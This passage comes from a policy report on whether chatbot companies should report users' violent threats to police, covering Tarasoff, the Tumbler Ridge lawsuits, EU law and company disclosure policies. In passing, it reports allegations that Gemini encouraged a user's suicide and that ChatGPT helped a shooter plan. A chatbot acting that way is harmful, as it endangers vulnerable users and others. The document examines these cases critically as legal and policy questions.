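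In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), California put the rule into a statute in 1985, and therapists there can now meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Twenty-nine states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 allow them to disclose a threat without requiring it, and four recognize no duty.

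California's statute is narrower than the court's original wording. A therapist has a duty to protect only if the patient has communicated to the therapist a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who fails to notice that a patient is dangerous therefore does not breach this duty if the patient has made no threat.

*Tarasoff*'s requirement of an identifiable victim is a problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. The reported chats from the banned account concerned a shopping mall, and nothing in the reports suggests that a reviewer could have identified any of the eight people the account holder killed. The plaintiffs therefore need a court to extend *Tarasoff* to a chatbot company and probably also to relax this requirement. Courts in some later cases have relaxed it by asking only whether the harm was foreseeable.

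### A narrow duty for AI companies

Lior wants courts to consider a limited version of the duty for AI companies. She argues that *Tarasoff* rests on having special knowledge of a danger and a particular responsibility for the person who poses it, and that this reasoning can extend to new relationships. In one respect she thinks the duty suits AI companies better than therapists, because a chatbot company can warn someone without breaking a professional promise of confidentiality.

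Weak confidentiality makes it easier to impose a duty to disclose, but it's an odd reason for imposing one. Users confide in chatbots partly because they don't realize how little protection they have. If legislators gave chats stronger protection, as privacy advocates want, this part of Lior's argument would be much weaker.

In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior limits the duty to report to cases in which software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case. The duty could start with the most serious and credible threats. OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account would meet the flagging and review conditions.

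The comparison with therapists fails in several ways, some of which Lior discusses herself. A therapist has taken on a patient's care and, like a school's threat-assessment team, can question him, which a reviewer at OpenAI can't do. A therapist also has a limited number of patients, while OpenAI has a billion users. Even trained therapists find violence hard to predict.

On the other hand, a company may have a complete record of months of conversation, whereas a therapist might have an hour a week and some notes. Its chatbot may also have helped the user plan, for instance by answering questions about ammunition, whereas a therapist who stayed silent about Poddar would only have failed to stop him. Such help is a reason to hold the company responsible for its chatbot's replies, which is separate from a duty to call the police.

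Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm too. She discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself so that he and the chatbot could be together. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. Google might have satisfied such a duty by restricting the account or alerting an emergency contact, without a police visit.

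### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI on 9 March 2026 (Associated Press, 2026). Seven suits followed in federal court in California on 29 April, including one on behalf of 12-year-old Maya Gebala (Michigan Public, 2026). The families' law firm told GX94 that the families sued in California partly because of caps on damages. Another 30 people who had been at the school sued on 2 September.

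British Columbia and the local school board filed their own 39-page complaint on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, as saying that the province sued in California because that was where OpenAI knew that "serious things were happening in that chat". The province wants OpenAI to pay costs including the emergency response, health care, and a replacement school, and it wants a court to order changes to ChatGPT.

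According to the briefing *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Parminder Kumar Sharma, 2026), the eight claims in the province's complaint match the first eight in one of the families' complaints word for word. The table shows six of these claims, with the main point on which each remains untested.

| Claim | What British Columbia alleges | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent failure to warn the police | Reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, but leaders refused | Whether *Tarasoff* extends to an AI company |
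| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had banned for violent misuse | Whether a company can "entrust" a chatbot to someone, as one might lend a car |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI knowingly continued to give the shooter substantial help | Whether OpenAI had actual knowledge and intent |
| Negligent failure to warn users and the public | OpenAI did not disclose known risks | Whether anyone would have intervened if warned |
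| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats, then did it carelessly | Whether the authorities or the public relied on it |
| Negligent design | OpenAI built ChatGPT to engage and validate users without reliably refusing | Whether a safer design was feasible |

The undertaking claim could discourage other companies from publishing referral policies, because doing so gives plaintiffs a promise to hold them to. The claim also has a timing problem, because OpenAI's best-known description of its referrals appeared in August 2025, two months after it had decided not to report the account. The authorities might still have relied on that description during the six months before the attack, but the province would have to show that they did.

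All the claims that depend on OpenAI not having contacted police also raise the question of causation. British Columbia alleges in its complaint that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." OpenAI can point to the police visits and gun seizures that gave no lasting protection. In a civil case, the province doesn't have to prove causation with certainty, but it will have to prove more than that a call "could have" prevented the tragedy.

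Privacy may be a weak defense for OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware, the province argues that OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with governments to protect the public. OpenAI was therefore free under its own policy to call the police, but this doesn't show that the law required it to.

By 18 September, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the families' suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The company says British Columbia is the appropriate place for the dispute. The province has opposed dismissing its own case, arguing that the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

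By 5 December, no ruling had been reported on which court should hear the cases or whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. In her order on the chat logs, Corley called ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor with mental-health problems "a central issue in these cases". A court that focuses on the replies could hold OpenAI liable for an unsafe product without ruling on its failure to call the police. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also faces a safety lawsuit in Florida.

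### The European duty to report

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, as published by Germany's federal criminal police (BKA), already requires "hosting services", which store information at a user's request, to report threats to life. This requirement is much broader than the permission in US law.

| | US emergency exception | EU Article 18 |
|---|---|---|
| May or must the company report? | May | Must, promptly |
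| What triggers it? | A good-faith belief that an emergency requires disclosure without delay | Information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety |
| Does it cover past crimes? | Only while the danger continues | Yes |
| What does the company send? | Communications relating to the emergency | All relevant information it has |

Article 18 also covers crimes that are "likely to take place", even if they aren't imminent. OpenAI's threshold of an "imminent and credible" risk could therefore be too high for Europe if the article applies to ChatGPT. The article mostly wouldn't cover suicidal users, because suicide isn't a crime in most countries. The Act doesn't oblige companies to monitor everything their users write, so the duty to report begins only when a company becomes aware of something suspicious.

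Article 18 applies to chatbots only if they count as hosting services. Tech Policy Press argues that they do, because they store prompts at users' request. That is a natural reading for ChatGPT, which keeps a history that users can reopen. But storage is arguably incidental to the service, since most people use a chatbot to get an answer.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the same Act. Forkast reports that it had 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU and about four months to comply with the resulting obligations. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Commission looked at what the service does, so a chatbot that can search the web counts as a search engine. The designation doesn't settle whether Article 18 applies to ChatGPT, because that article covers hosting services. The Commission could treat ChatGPT's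 search function as a search engine and its stored chats as hosting.

It is also somewhat unclear how the article works for the companies it already covers. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026) summarizes a seven-week consultation meant to help national authorities supervise compliance. To be safe, a company could report more.

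### Proposals to make reporting compulsory

Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers raised the possibility of legislation. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said that if OpenAI didn't make changes quickly, "the government's going to be making changes" (Osman, 2026, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*). The government was then drafting bills on privacy and online harms but had not decided whether either would cover chatbots. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of Parliament, said her party was willing to work on a bill but not at the expense of free speech.

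In September, Niki Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable for crimes arising from their technology. This would go further than a reporting rule, since a company could be prosecuted for crimes its chatbot encouraged. California's Adam's Law instead requires crisis referrals and alerts to parents.

On 3 December 2026, 21 American state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others through a group called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, asking them to act voluntarily. WSOC-TV reports that the prosecutors want the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or to mental-health crisis teams. They also want chatbots to enter a "crisis protocol" if a user shows an interest in guns along with violent or suicidal intent, and they don't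 want the user to be able to cancel it by calling the conversation role-play.

An advantage of the prosecutors' proposal is that companies could refer a suicidal gun owner to a crisis team instead of the police. The irreversible protocol is more troublesome for a crime writer who mentions a character's gun and despair in the same message. In their letters, the prosecutors also criticize OpenAI for having no mandatory policy of alerting the police, although the company has said since April that it notifies them of imminent and credible risks. The prosecutors may mean that nobody outside the company can make it do so.

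In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes compulsory reporting. He warns that low standards for reporting could expose users to police investigations over private writing. He also doubts that such a rule could be limited to chatbots, since technology companies also handle emails, text messages and stored documents. He would instead require companies to publish their full standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to the police. If the standards proved too strict, the government could then help develop uniform ones.

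Geist's approach would fix some of the problems that make OpenAI's record hard to judge. Yearly totals would show whether referrals were rising, but a transparency law would also need to require figures on outcomes. Publication alone also wouldn't protect people if a company openly set its threshold for referrals too high, at least until a government acted. The Walrus' *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* adds the practical objection that chatbots are far worse at spotting real danger than people assume.

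João Pedro de Mello Barreto takes a middle position. According to Cheon and colleagues' summary of his 2025 commentary, he proposed safeguards for laws that would require companies to monitor and report misuse of AI. His safeguards include data minimization and legal process, which Cheon and colleagues also want, and purpose limitation and independent oversight. In a law on violent threats, purpose limitation could stop the police from using a chat to charge the user with a minor drug offense. An independent body could inspect a sample of cases, including those the company decided not to report.

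These safeguards would make a reporting law much less harmful to people reported by mistake. They wouldn't reduce the number of mistakes unless the oversight body could also raise a threshold that was too low. They also wouldn't solve the Fourth Amendment problem with any US law that orders companies to monitor conversations.

### What happens when only silence is costly

A law or court ruling that penalizes companies for failing to report, but never for reporting the wrong person, would encourage them to report far too many people.

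Suppose a company expects to lose $50 million if it does not report a user who then attacks someone. A report costs it $5,000 in staff time and ends its liability, whatever the police do next. Reporting is then cheaper whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 10,000 ($5,000 divided by $50 million). At that threshold, 9,999 out of 10,000 reported users would attack no one.

If a mistaken police visit does $45,000 worth of harm to the user and the company has to pay for it, the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,000. If a report also prevents only one attack in five, the threshold that makes sense for society as a whole is about 1 in 200. The company in the first example would report people 50 times less likely to attack than that.

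The imbalance in favor of reporting doesn't depend on the exact figures, which could be very different in reality. Companies also have other reasons to hold back, such as the fear of losing users. The US emergency exception makes the imbalance worse because a company that reports in good faith faces little legal risk from the person it reported. California's rule for therapists has a similar weakness, since a therapist satisfies the duty by notifying the victim and the police, even if neither can act usefully on the warning.

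Courts could reduce the imbalance by asking whether the company reached its decision carefully, as Geist suggests, instead of whether it turned out to be wrong. A company that had trained reviewers, followed a sensible written standard and recorded its reasons would have a defense even after an attack. Legislators could also make companies pay for careless reports. Such a law would need to give some protection to reviewers who act quickly in a real emergency, or they might wait too long.

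Lior warns that liability under a broad duty might also lead companies to stop monitoring conversations, because they cannot report what they do not know. She expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense, but such ignorance may be hard to condemn when it also benefits users' privacy. In May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which, according to Christakis, it cannot read a user's conversation with Meta AI. A duty based on what a company knows would not cover those chats, and Meta would have to abandon the design to comply with a duty to monitor them.

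## What six companies tell users about referral

US law mostly lets chatbot companies decide when to report a user, so users have to look for the rules in the companies' own policies. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, using the eight criteria they had developed for a justified referral. None of the six companies publishes enough for a user to predict when it would call the police.

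### How the study worked

Cheon and colleagues analyzed 27 documents, made up of privacy policies, terms of service, safety notices, and the companies' policies and reports on government requests. Six each came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, four from Google, three from Microsoft and two from xAI. Three of the researchers independently answered eight questions about each company, such as whether it limits referrals to imminent harm and whether it promises to tell the user afterward. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 answers, and a two-to-one majority decided the other seven.

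This level of agreement shows that the evaluators applied a rule consistently, but not that they chose the right rule. In the first round, they treated the broad sharing clauses in privacy policies as defining what a company might refer, and all three agreed that OpenAI had not limited its referrals to imminent physical danger. They then adopted a rule that a document dealing specifically with referral takes priority over a general one. When they redid the affected judgments, all three agreed that OpenAI had limited its referrals. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, report the results under both rules, and reprint the wording behind each judgment so that readers can check it.

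### What the companies write

The table summarizes the companies' wording as of 9–12 October 2026.

| Company | Risks it names | Who decides | Who receives the report | What it may send | What it explains in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety notice: imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Privacy policy: also rights, property and rule-breaking | Trained staff | Law enforcement | Personal data, including use of the service | The steps from detection to referral, and a general threshold |
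| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not stated | Law enforcement, government authorities and others | Prompts, replies, actions and anything else | Situations only |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated | Not stated | "Personal information" | Purpose only |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Not stated | Law enforcement | "Limited information", which can include emails and files | Situations only |
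| Meta | Seven situations, from emergencies to fraud | Not stated | Law enforcement, government authorities and others | "Information" | Situations, and that detection can lead to contact with the police |
| xAI | Danger to anyone's personal safety; harm to rights and property | Not stated | "Others" | Prompts and replies | Purpose only |

Some of these entries look more restrictive than they are. Meta mentions "risk of death or imminent bodily harm" only as an example of an emergency, and emergencies are one of seven situations in which it shares information with the police and others. Another is "investigating suspicious activity", which could describe almost anything. The list of seven is also incomplete, because Meta introduces it with "such as".

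Microsoft comes closest to answering a user's question directly. On its page about government requests, it says it sometimes gives governments data without a formal legal request in emergencies involving danger of death or serious physical injury. It adds that it may also report crimes against itself, its employees or its customers, which need not involve violence. Microsoft wrote this page for the whole company, and Cheon and colleagues found nothing confirming that it applies to Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. If it doesn't, Copilot users have only the general privacy statement, which doesn't limit how much Microsoft can send.

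Google says it may give a government agency information to prevent a death or serious physical harm, and mentions bomb threats, school shootings and suicide prevention. This probably covers only cases in which an agency has asked for information, because the passage appears under a heading about emergency requests and adds that Google still considers "these requests" in light of the law. A user could reasonably mistake it for Google's referral policy. For reports Google makes on its own initiative, the policy has little beyond a general clause about protecting rights, property and safety.

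The rules for Grok, xAI's chatbot, depend on where the user opens it. The policy that Cheon and colleagues examined covers the Grok app and website, while the social network X has its own policy for Grok conversations on X.

The policies also leave suicidal users unsure whether companies will refer them to the police. OpenAI is the only one of the six to have said that it doesn't refer self-harm cases. The other five don't rule it out in the documents Cheon and colleagues examined. Anthropic, for example, says Claude should direct suicidal users to helplines, professionals, friends or family, but doesn't say whether its staff might also contact the police.

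### OpenAI's narrow notice and broad privacy policy

OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 safety notice that it contacts the police when a user's chats point to an "imminent and credible risk" to other people. Its US privacy policy, updated that September, is much broader, allowing OpenAI to share personal data, including information about how someone uses ChatGPT, with "government authorities, industry peers, or other third parties". OpenAI may do this to protect its rights or property, to protect users or the public, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its rules or the law.

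Ryan Schaefer, a Missouri student, told ChatGPT that he had smashed windshields on campus. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI could decide that he had broken the law and send his chats to the police. The notice wouldn't cover his case, because the damage was done and nobody was in danger.

OpenAI says in its privacy policy that it shares data "in compliance with the law", which could rule out reporting Schaefer. If the Stored Communications Act protects chats, its emergency exception wouldn't cover a confession to past vandalism. But users would need to know the Act to see this limit, and it is unsettled whether the Act applies to ChatGPT.

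OpenAI has continued to use the broad clause since publishing its referral criteria. The privacy policy it used in South Korea in April, the month of the safety notice, had the same wording about government authorities and industry peers (OpenAI, 2026). When OpenAI updated the US policy in September, it kept the clause and didn't add the notice's threshold or explain which document takes priority.

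Cheon and colleagues consider this gap their most important finding, and it changes their results considerably.

| Which companies … | If the specific notice governs | If the general policy governs |
|---|---|---|
| limit referral to danger to life or physical safety? | OpenAI | None |
| limit referral to imminent danger? | OpenAI | None |
| limit how much information they send? | Microsoft | None |
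| state that a person reviews the case first? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| require an identifiable target? | None | None |
| state which facts decide a case? | None | None |
| promise to tell the user afterward? | None | None |

There is a reasonable case that the notice should take precedence over the privacy policy, because it is specifically about violence and describes OpenAI's actual practice, while the policy describes what the company may do. On this reading the two documents are consistent, since OpenAI can reserve a broad right and use only a small part of it. The problem for users is that OpenAI could start using more of that right without changing its privacy policy.

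Even the notice may be less restrictive than the middle column suggests. OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when there is an imminent and credible risk, but it didn't say that it does so only then. It has also volunteered information after the danger had passed. It gave police information about an account it believed belonged to the suspect after the Florida State University shooting, and about both of the attacker's accounts after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Few people would object to either disclosure, but a user who took the notice as a complete list of when OpenAI contacts the police wouldn't have expected them.

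Companies presumably keep broad clauses because they can't foresee every danger and want to avoid liability. But the clauses can create legal trouble. British Columbia cites OpenAI's privacy policy in its lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge, arguing that the company was free to call the police about the shooter but didn't.

Cheon and colleagues suggest that OpenAI add a sentence to its privacy policy stating that referrals of conversations follow the safety notice. OpenAI would also need to list the other cases in which it reports users, such as after an attack. It would then have less freedom, but only slightly less if it already follows the notice in practice.

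### Anthropic's different standards

Anthropic has a broad standard for reporting a user on its own initiative and a narrower one for emergency requests from the police. Under its privacy policy effective 10 September 2026, it may share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm need not be imminent or physical. Anthropic goes further in its consumer terms and reserves the right to report information about a user to law enforcement "at our sole discretion".

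An officer who asks for a user's data without a warrant faces a stricter test. Anthropic's policy on government requests allows disclosure only in an emergency that may result in "imminent physical harm or death", and only if the company believes that providing the information without delay may prevent it. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, Anthropic's report on government requests uses a similar test, the "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person".

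Suppose a user tells Claude that he plans to burn down an empty warehouse next month. If the police ask Anthropic for his chats without a warrant, the request should fail, because nobody is about to be hurt. But Anthropic's privacy policy would allow it to send the same chats to the police without being asked.

Treating the two situations differently has some justification. An emergency request lets the police avoid getting a warrant, so a company has good reason to be suspicious of weak ones. When a company volunteers a chat, its own staff have usually read it and no investigator is pressing them for an answer. These differences might justify giving Anthropic more discretion over whether a threat is credible, but they don't explain why damage to property should be enough for a referral and not for an emergency request. In both cases the police receive the user's chats, and he has no more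 say in one than in the other.

Anthropic may report much less than its wording allows. Its publicly known reports from Claude chats concerned threats to shoot or bomb people, and none was only about property. If those reports are typical, Anthropic could narrow the clause without changing what its staff do.

Cheon and colleagues mention another possible reading, in which the emergency exception also covers reports that Anthropic makes without a request. Imminent physical danger would then be one stated ground for a referral, but Anthropic's broader grounds would remain.

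Users also have to keep up with changes. ConductAtlas, which compares versions of company policies, shows that Anthropic replaced its privacy policy dated 12 January 2026 with one published on 8 June, which took effect a month later. The September version was therefore at least the third that year.

### Telling the user afterward

None of the six companies promises to tell a user that it has reported them. All except xAI have a general policy of telling users when a government agency requests their data, with exceptions for emergencies and legal bans. Google and Meta say they will notify the user later if an emergency prevented them from doing so at the time.

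OpenAI will normally tell a user before it gives their ChatGPT conversations to the police under a warrant. But it hasn't promised to tell the user when it sends conversations to the police on its own initiative, even though no judge has reviewed the case.

People whom the police arrest or visit will usually find out about the referral even if the company doesn't tell them. Other users may never find out, because the police read a report about them and dismissed it, or checked it without contacting them. Many of these users were probably harmless. If they don't know about the report, they can't explain that the threat was, for example, dialogue for a novel, ask the police to correct their records, or complain to the company about its mistake.

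Telling users immediately that they have been reported would often be a bad idea, though. A man who learns he has been reported for threatening his former girlfriend may go after her before the police arrive, or delete evidence. The Tumbler Ridge shooter became more careful after OpenAI told her she was banned. Cheon and colleagues therefore recommend telling users only once the danger has ended. The company could wait longer, or say nothing, if a notice would increase the risk, obstruct an investigation or break a legal duty of confidentiality, but it should record its reasons.

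A company can't easily tell when the danger has ended, since the police may not report back. It could set a default date for telling the user, such as 90 days after the referral, and ask the police shortly beforehand whether they object. Police might object routinely, so the company would also need to decide how good a reason it requires. Even with many exceptions, some users who now hear nothing would learn of the referral.

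### Why transparency reports miss referrals

Large technology companies publish regular reports on how often governments request their users' data. These reports don't count referrals, because companies make those without a government request. OpenAI published the following figures for July–December 2025.

| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, without chats | 224 | 146 | 307 |
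| Chats | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |

These figures show that OpenAI handed over chats in response to 83% of the requests for them. They also show that it received 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as in the previous six months. No comparable figures are available for referrals.

Police may now learn about ChatGPT conversations more often through referrals than through requests. The 146 requests for chats average about 73 per quarter, whereas OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, requests were rising quickly, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of a conversation it usually sends. But if the figures are roughly comparable, OpenAI's regular reports leave out a large share of the cases in which police receive users' chats.

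A police request counted in these reports can also result from a referral. If OpenAI sends the police an excerpt of a user's chats and they return with a warrant for the rest, the warrant presumably counts as an ordinary request, and a reader would assume that the police had suspected the user first.

Tom's Hardware noticed the same gap at Anthropic, which listed no emergency requests from law enforcement for the second half of 2025 and didn't count its own referrals. If Anthropic keeps this format, its report for the second half of 2026 won't show its referral of the Florida woman who threatened a sheriff's office.

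Companies could count referrals without much difficulty. Meta has published a yearly total for its reports to emergency services about suicidal Facebook and Instagram users, and OpenAI disclosed its quarterly figure in a blog post. Publishing a total reveals nothing about individual users and doesn't help attackers avoid detection.

### OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report

OpenAI may fill part of this gap in early 2027, when it plans to publish its first Community Safety Report. According to Rijo, the report will cover July to December 2026, and a new edition will follow every six months. OpenAI has promised to explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other safety problems, and to assess how well its safeguards work. The report will also include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data".

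OpenAI has promised "meaningful findings", but it will decide which findings count as meaningful, and it hasn't said what the data will be. Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to breaking referrals down by country or publishing the number of banned accounts.

The choice of period also limits what outsiders can learn from the first edition. OpenAI described its looser referral criteria in February 2026, so all cases from July onward will come after the change. Without figures for 2025, readers won't be able to tell how much the new criteria increased referrals. If OpenAI gives a total for the six months, readers could subtract the roughly 200 referrals it has already disclosed for the third quarter and learn something about the trend.

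A total also wouldn't show whether the referrals were justified unless OpenAI published what the police found. OpenAI may not know this for every case, but even the share of referrals for which it heard back would be worth knowing.

### Limits of the document study

Cheon and colleagues studied what companies publish, which may differ from what their staff do. The researchers found no document in which a company sets different referral criteria for different countries, but a Mother Jones source said that OpenAI's trigger for a referral can vary with national rules. If so, OpenAI has criteria that users can't find in any of the documents.

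The three evaluators also wrote the study, so they were applying their own criteria, and other researchers might choose different ones. For example, failing to require an identifiable target counts against every company, but a company could reasonably reply that it should still report a user who announces a massacre without naming a place.

These policies change often, so the results may go out of date, although xAI's 11 October update to its privacy policy didn't change the relevant wording. The results also cover only US companies with general-purpose chatbots. Users of Chinese or European chatbots, or of companion apps (which simulate a friend or partner), can't assume that the same rules apply to them.

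### A model disclosure

A company could tell users most of what they need to know on one page. The sample below, for an imaginary company, follows Cheon and colleagues on which document governs, the threshold, the exception, self-harm, human review, what the company sends and notice to the user. It adds time limits, a rule for past attacks and published figures.

| What a user needs to know | Sample wording |
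|---|---|
| Which document governs | "We report conversations to the police on our own initiative only as described here, even where our privacy policy is broader." |
| The threshold | "Someone other than you must be in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and we must be able to tell which person, place or group is at risk." |
| The exception | "If the time or target is unclear, we report you only if you seem to intend an attack, have taken a real step toward it and could realistically carry it out." |
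| The deciding facts | "We look for a target, a weapon, a time and preparations. We also look for signs that you are joking, venting or writing fiction." |
| Past attacks | "If we learn that a user may have killed or seriously injured someone, we may give the police relevant information." |
| Self-harm | "We don't report a risk of suicide to the police. We offer crisis support and, if you have chosen a contact, may alert that person." |
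| Who decides, and how fast | "A trained employee reads the conversation before we report it. We aim to review urgent flags within an hour, day or night." |
| Who receives the report | "We contact the local police if we know where the danger is, and otherwise a national police force. We list any country with different rules below." |
| What we send | "We send the threat, the messages around it, including the chatbot's replies, and the details needed to identify the people involved. The police need legal process to get more." |
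| Notice | "We tell you within 90 days unless that would endanger someone, obstruct an investigation or break the law." |
| Results | "Every six months, we publish the number of reports by country and what the police told us they found." |

Schaefer could have worked out from this page that the company wouldn't volunteer his confession to the police, although the police could still get it with a warrant. A user who wrote that he had bought a gun to attack his workplace could expect the company to report him even if he hadn't chosen a day.

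Other cases would remain hard to predict, because a reviewer still has to decide whether someone means what they wrote. A woman who complains that she could strangle her brother has named a target, and she can't be certain the reviewer will recognize a figure of speech. Examples would help her more than further definitions. OpenAI has promised anonymized examples in its report, and the most useful ones for users would be conversations that its reviewers found alarming but decided not to refer to law enforcement, with the reasons for each decision.

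## User backlash and the effect on what people tell chatbots

A user who can't predict when a company would call the police may tell its chatbot less. The anger at OpenAI in August 2025 is easy to document, but it is much harder to find out whether people then changed what they typed.

### The reaction to OpenAI's disclosure

Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected responses from lawyers, academics, a novelist, an AI developer and others. Many objected that armed police often make a mental-health crisis worse. Al-Sibai noted that police had killed a man earlier that year during a crisis involving AI-related delusions.

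Others expected the monitoring to expand. Charles McGuinness, the developer, recalled Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US government surveillance and large technology companies' role in it. He thought it reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT was already forwarding "interesting" material to the government. He gave no evidence, but the broader expectation that monitoring would expand has proved fairly accurate. Within six months OpenAI had loosened its criteria, and its referrals have since risen sharply, though its stated purpose is still to prevent violence.

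Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, raised a concern about people who write about crime for a living. Defense lawyers describe their clients' alleged offenses in detail, so using a chatbot that might report those conversations puts confidentiality at risk. OpenAI's threshold for reporting should exclude most of this material because it concerns past events. But a lawyer could have a confidentiality problem as soon as an OpenAI reviewer opens the chat, even if the reviewer then dismisses the flag.

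Some people thought the policy's critics had helped bring it about. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free-speech organization, called the policy a predictable response to lawsuits and a press campaign that blamed OpenAI for what unwell users did. A commenter under Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* (2025) complained that people who had demanded scanning for suicide risk days earlier were now surprised that OpenAI scanned chats. Another replied that people in a crowd disagree with each other. A third, who liked to type outrageous things to see how ChatGPT responded, said the policy policed "thought crime".

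These reactions show which arguments people made, but not how many users agreed with them. Al-Sibai picked striking posts, and Slashdot's readers are unusually interested in technology.

### Did OpenAI contradict itself?

Al-Sibai thought the policy seemed to contradict Altman, who had recently called for chats to have the kind of privacy people get with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. But therapists' confidentiality also has an exception for serious threats, so a company that reported only imminent violence would be following the therapist's rule fairly closely. Several Slashdot commenters pointed out this exception, although one wrongly suggested that doctors and therapists must generally report their clients' past crimes too.

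The comparison works less well for OpenAI's privacy policy, which is much broader than a therapist's exceptions to confidentiality. Altman's warning in July was also about courts forcing OpenAI to produce chats, so users who heard it could reasonably have concluded that the company would otherwise keep their conversations private. He was clearer in September 2025, when he argued for strong legal protection of chats but made exceptions for the most serious risks.

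In her first article on the disclosure, Al-Sibai noted another apparent conflict. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over its use of their work and wanted large numbers of ChatGPT logs as evidence. OpenAI resisted, citing its users' privacy.

A company can consistently refuse a bulk request for the chats of people who aren't suspected of anything and still report one user who seems about to kill someone. But resisting the publishers also helped OpenAI defend itself in court, so the case is poor evidence of how much privacy the company would protect when doing so would hurt its own interests.

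### The opposite complaint in 2026

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, critics blamed OpenAI for keeping the shooter's conversations private. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief addressed to two Canadian ministers, criticized the company for banning the shooter's account without contacting the police. The brief also objected that American companies were making such decisions and no Canadian regulator could examine them.

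CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, compared chatbot companies with banks, which have to report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism. It argued that no institution should set its own reporting standard when public safety is at risk.

The law professor Robert Diab rejects the comparison in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, arguing that a chatbot company has to interpret language and predict behavior, usually with little knowledge of the user's life. Some commentators have suggested that companies report to an independent body of threat-assessment professionals, which would decide what to pass to the police. Diab thinks this could reduce overreporting but points out that companies would still have to scan everyone's conversations to supply the reports.

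Critics in 2025 and 2026 disagreed about whether OpenAI should report more or fewer conversations to the police, but many on both sides objected that the company alone decided which private conversations to report, using criteria no outsider could check. A published standard with outside oversight would address part of both sides' objections, but it wouldn't satisfy people who oppose any scanning or those who want every threat reported.

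The best poll on reporting comes from Canada. In March 2026, a month after the shooting, the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 adults whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics. The results shown here, for the youngest and oldest groups, come from the institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026).

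| Should companies have to report? | All | Men 18–34 | Men 55+ | Women 18–34 | Women 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, even if only potentially illegal | 32% | 17% | 43% | 25% | 46% |
| Yes, if illegal | 45% | 47% | 40% | 51% | 41% |
| No | 9% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| Not sure | 15% | 21% | 10% | 19% | 11% |

77% favored some kind of compulsory reporting, but the question didn't mention violence or imminence. Read literally, it would cover a user who asks about buying cannabis in a country that bans it. Many respondents were probably thinking of the shooting. The poll is good evidence that Canadians wanted companies to report more, but much weaker evidence that they wanted companies to report everything illegal.

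In a nationally representative survey of 1,454 Canadians, 79% were concerned about privacy violations by chatbots (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, 2026). The Logic, a business news site, found that 72% of the subscribers who answered its survey wanted the coming online-harms law to address a duty to report threats. Its subscribers aren't a representative sample, and some also had privacy concerns about other parts of the plan.

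### What users know and accept

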